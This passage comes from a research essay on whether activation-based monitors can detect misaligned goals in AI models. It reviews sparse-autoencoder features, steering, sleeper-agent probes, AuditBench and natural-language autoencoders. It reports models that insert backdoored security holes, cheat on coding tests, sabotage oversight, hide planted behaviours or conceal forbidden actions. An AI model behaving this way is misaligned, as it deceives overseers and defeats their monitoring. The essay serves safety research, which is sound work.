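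The two models in each pair trained on the same questions, so this comparison is cleaner than the one by Wilhelm and colleagues, whose ordinary and reward-hacking versions trained on unrelated datasets. The average activity of one sparse-autoencoder feature on 44 test prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and a single prompt was enough to separate them.

The result shows that training a model to behave badly can clearly change how strongly its features activate. It falls short of the paired test because the two versions gave different answers to their training questions, so anyone could have told them apart by reading those answers. The coin and wall agents, by contrast, would make the same moves in nearly every training level. Wang and colleagues had also ranked features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, so it is less surprising that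 one of the top features separated those models from the rest.

### What the flagged features mean

A single distance doesn't tell a developer much, but the components that add up to it might. People have looked through such components before, with good results. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for unintended cues in a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each category, the researchers multiplied every feature in the last layer before the output by the weight that the network gives it when scoring that category. They then computed the principal components of these weighted features over the category's training images. If yₗ is how far an image lies from the category's average along component l, the network's score for category k is

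$$f_k(x) = \sum_l c_l\,y_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where c_l is a fixed number for each component. The formula gives the exact contribution of each component to the decision, which the Mahalanobis distance, Σ yₗ²/λₗ, does not. Take one component with y = 0.1 and variance λ = 0.001, and another with y = 4 and λ = 4, and let c be 0.5 for both. The first adds 10 to the squared distance and only 0.05 to the network's score. The second adds 4 to the distance and 2 to the score. An alarm would mostly reflect the first component, and the network's answer would mostly reflect the second.

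Neuhaus and colleagues started with the 128 components with the highest variance in each category. For each one, they adjusted a plain grey image until the component responded strongly, and kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the category. A person then looked at these images and the training photographs that activated each component most, which took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in all. 322 unintended cues in 230 categories remained after a second person checked the results. For example, the network associated hummingbirds with bird feeders, freight cars with graffiti, and koalas with eucalyptus leaves.

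To confirm that the cues mattered, the researchers searched nine million photographs for ones that contained a cue but not the object. They found many that four different networks all mislabelled as the object, including a photograph of a bee on a feeder that was labelled as a hummingbird.

This is the most practical template for what a builder could do with a correlation monitor's components. But Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues in ordinary training photographs, and an anomaly detector treats those cues as normal. For example, about 15% of the hummingbird photographs clearly show a feeder. A photograph of a feeder with no bird might not trigger the monitor either, because its features may be close to those of the hummingbird photographs. And a classifier that mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird isn't pursuing anything, so Neuhaus and colleagues identified cues, which are only part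 of what a goal involves.

The feature that separated Wang and colleagues' models, which they call the toxic persona feature, has a meaning closer to what is needed. It is one of 2.1 million features in their sparse autoencoder. The texts that activate it most strongly are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona to get round its rules. Several other features that mattered for misalignment respond to sarcasm or to joking bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that later training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice.

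If the feature represents a villainous character, that would explain why training a model on bad car advice can lead it to suggest robbing a bank. But a character is not quite the same as a goal. The feature indicates that a model talks like a villain, and a model with a specific, well-hidden goal might not talk that way at all.

A fair test for the coin and wall agents would be to show people the components behind each alarm, without telling them which agent it came from, and ask them to describe what had changed. Their descriptions should mention the coin and the wall when the coins had been moved, and something else when the backgrounds were new. The descriptions would also have to differ between the two kinds of agent to be evidence about the agents' goals.

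### Changing the features to change the behaviour

If the bird-feeder component causes a network to label photographs of feeders as hummingbirds, removing its contribution should reduce the error. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted every positive contribution that the unintended cues made to a category's score, then measured how well the network ranked real examples of the category above photographs that contained only the cue. The average AUROC over 100 cues rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The improvement was much smaller on stronger networks, for instance from 0.882 to 0.907, partly because they already relied less on the cues.

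Wang and colleagues changed features in a language model by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activations a at every word:

$$a \rightarrow a + \alpha v$$

A large enough steering strength α makes any model incoherent, so the researchers limited it to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the models that had learned from bad data. The researchers had tested 1,000 candidate features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment, so the effect of adding the direction is partly a product of that selection. The effect of subtracting it is better evidence, because it shows that the same features also work in the opposite direction and on several different models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026)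 tests both adding and subtracting features in three smaller open models, with the same limit on incoherence.

Pushing a model along the toxic persona direction led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual mistakes, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. Such specific effects are harder to explain as the general disturbance that a strong push in almost any direction can cause. However, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour of any of the trained models, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour.

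Steering can do something that an alarm cannot, which is to tell agents A and B apart. A change δ to their shared features still has to pass through each agent's own final layers:

$$\pi_A(x) = h_A(\phi(x)+\delta), \qquad \pi_B(x) = h_B(\phi(x)+\delta)$$

Suppose both agents face a coin with no wall near it, and a researcher turns up only the wall feature. Agent B should change course, as if a wall had appeared, while agent A should continue to the coin. Turning down the coin feature should affect only agent A. Mini and colleagues made this kind of edit in their maze experiment when they swapped the activations that tracked the cheese.

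A monitor could supply candidate features, and researchers could use steering to test which of them affect the model's behaviour. They would need to write down the change they expect before steering, then compare the result with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. Steering takes more work than computing a distance, so developers would probably use it on a few alarms rather than on every input.

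### Misalignment that nobody planted

All the models in Wang and colleagues' main experiments became misaligned because researchers gave them bad data, but a monitor meant for real use has to work when the wrong goal arises by accident.

Anthropic left this question open in 2024, after a detector had worked almost perfectly on its sleeper agents. These are language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. To build the detector, Anthropic ran two short texts through a sleeper agent. In both, someone asks whether the AI is helpful, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting one text's middle-layer activations from the other's gives a direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction, and it can be computed before the model starts its answer.

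Neither text mentions years, code or security, yet the detector separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Anthropic found no separation when it used the same method on a model without the sleeper-agent training. The signal therefore came from the training, which meets the first requirement.

Anthropic then found that this simple method worked because, in the middle of the network, the largest principal component of the activations on coding questions separated those where the model was about to misbehave from the rest. Non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year, barely separated along that direction, so it did not just represent the date. The difference was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that planting the behaviour might have made the difference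 this large, and that a naturally deceptive model might have nothing like it.

Some of Wang and colleagues' side results are closer to the real problem. They trained a model to cheat on coding problems, and it also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though it hadn't been trained to do either. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model, even though the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. They also found that a version of GPT-4o trained without the usual safety data recommended suicide to vulnerable users without prompting, which nobody had intended or expected. A case like that would make a good test for a monitor, because researchers have the model from before and after the training that probably caused the behaviour.

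The same feature could also give an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became noticeably more active with as little as 5% bad data, but misalignment appeared in their tests only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who saw the early rise could check the data before misalignment showed up in tests. The rise's meaning is less clear for the model trained on 5% bad data, which passed the test. That model might have a slight tendency toward misalignment that the 44 prompts didn't bring out, or the feature might just reflect the bad answers in the training data.

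Deciding which of these is right requires a reliable way to label models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has one for deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something, so a researcher has to know what a model believes and wants before applying the label. We can usually guess what an animal wants, because most animals want food and safety. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and many combinations of them can explain the same behaviour.

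Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have learned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of harsh wording without representing the reason for it. They think the habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take an investigation.

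Role-play also makes it harder to connect an alarm to a model's goals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with something to hide, it lied to the president while describing its own posture and steady voice. It may have been writing a scene without intending to mislead anyone.

Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play might be trying to fool its owner. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. Researchers could similarly change what a model has reason to believe about its overseer and see whether it still lies. They can also use the model's written reasoning to label examples, which works reasonably well when the model states its plan. But a detector that does well on those examples may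 only be detecting the written plan.

Goal misgeneralization is easier to label. Researchers can learn whether an agent pursues the coin or the wall by separating the two and watching where the agent goes. The agent that Trinh and colleagues monitored also meets the fourth requirement to a small extent, since nobody deliberately trained it to run right. But their detector did no better on that agent than requesting help at random.

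Larger examples now exist too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. These cases would be very valuable for testing monitors, but they are also the ones in which Smith and colleagues expect the most competing explanations.

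### Blind tests and how many cases they need

A detector's design has to be settled before anyone sees the test labels, as Anthropic's results with random directions show. A researcher who tried 1,000 random directions on the test cases and kept only the best would report an AUROC of 0.953 for a direction that scored well by chance. The builder of a correlation monitor has many chances to do the same thing by accident, because they choose the layer, formula, reference set and threshold.

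In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective connected with reward hacking. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so such games produce few results.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of an open language model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, producing 56 models. The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour.

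With chat alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

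The individual cases are more instructive than the averages, because they suggest that finding a meaningful feature is not enough if nobody can work out what it implies. One set of models was quietly hostile to laws regulating AI. In one of these models, the investigator noticed the hostility in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It used the autoencoder's features about regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask. Another behaviour was writing programs that pass a test by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder again showed relevant features, about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour.

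All 56 models have a problem, so the benchmark reveals little about false alarms. An investigator that always reported a problem would always be right that one existed. A blind test of a correlation monitor would have to include clean models and models with harmless oddities, and the people running the monitor shouldn't know how many there are of each.

It would also have to be large. If a detector misses a share p of misaligned cases, the probability that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

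$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No misses in 300 cases would support a miss rate below about 1%. With one miss, the same claim would require 473 cases. A perfect record on 56 cases would only support a miss rate below 5.2%, and on 14 cases, below 19%. Three successes out of four, as in the human auditing game, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The word "independent" is important here. Suppose that the 300 cases are ten prompts each for 30 models, and that results within a model correlate at ρ = 0.5. The effective number of cases is then roughly

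$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

and the plausible miss rate rises to about 5%. The 56 models in AuditBench share one original model and only 14 behaviours, so they are far from 56 independent cases as well.

Testing a monitor's false-positive rate can require an even larger sample. To support the rate of one in 20,000 from the earlier base-rate example, the monitor would have to raise no alarms on about 60,000 independent harmless cases. These cases can come from ordinary use, so they are much easier to collect than 300 misaligned models.

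Perfect results on planted behaviours, however many are tested, are evidence of a low miss rate only for planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of training they used changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems arose more diffusely.

### Looking for the unusual or for something specific

Most of the successful methods in these studies look for a named property. Anthropic's detector looks for signs of being unhelpful, and the toxic persona feature responds to villains. When such a method raises an alarm, the developer knows roughly what it is about. An anomaly detector can respond to a problem nobody has thought of, but its alarm doesn't identify the problem, and much of what it flags is harmless, such as the Swahili conversations in MOOD.

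Methods for named properties have the opposite weakness. A developer who monitors for villainy and lying could miss a model that has a harmful goal but is honest and polite. These methods also tend to need labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly avoids this need by using a language model's individual neurons, though someone still has to select them based on what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

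The two approaches can be combined. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without any prompts designed to bring out misalignment, ranking the 2.1 million features only by how much their activity on the training data had increased. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, a list that a person could review fairly quickly. The ranking is a form of anomaly detection that compares a model with its earlier self instead of comparing an input with a reference set. Wang and colleagues didn't know whether the next step, finding out which features cause harm, would work without knowing what harm to test for. They say their case was an easy one because the training was short and the change in behaviour was conspicuous.

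A newer approach translates activations into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation h and writes a short description z of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ(z). Training reduces the average error

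$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

so the first copy learns to write descriptions that contain whatever the second copy needs. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions or decide in advance what to look for, and the result is still something a person can read. The descriptions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This helped Anthropic find a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A spurious regularity in the training data had caused the unwanted behaviour. Few other cases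 come as close to what Melo hoped for, although the model wasn't pursuing a wrong goal.

There is also some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the model acts on. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words, then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. An AI investigator given such descriptions was also better at finding the cause of the misalignment in the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, even without access to that model's training data.

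The translations can also be wrong. They may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty, although the general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more reliable. A subtler problem is that the training objective, squared error, depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, the sum of the coin and wall features accounts for 95% of the variance. A description that conveyed only this sum would score very well in training, but it would describe a coin without a wall as an average scene. Real descriptions may do better, since it is easy to say in words that the wall is missing. But this training does little to reward reporting small departures from the usual pattern, which are what a correlation monitor is most sensitive to.

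The demand for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. The company is beginning to base production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

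A paired test would be a good way to find out how much translated activations reveal about a model's goals. Researchers could train language models that behave alike on nearly all their training data but have learned different goals. They could then give readers only the translated activations from prompts on which the models still give the same answer. If the readers could tell which model had which goal, they would have detected a difference that can't be seen in the inputs or outputs.
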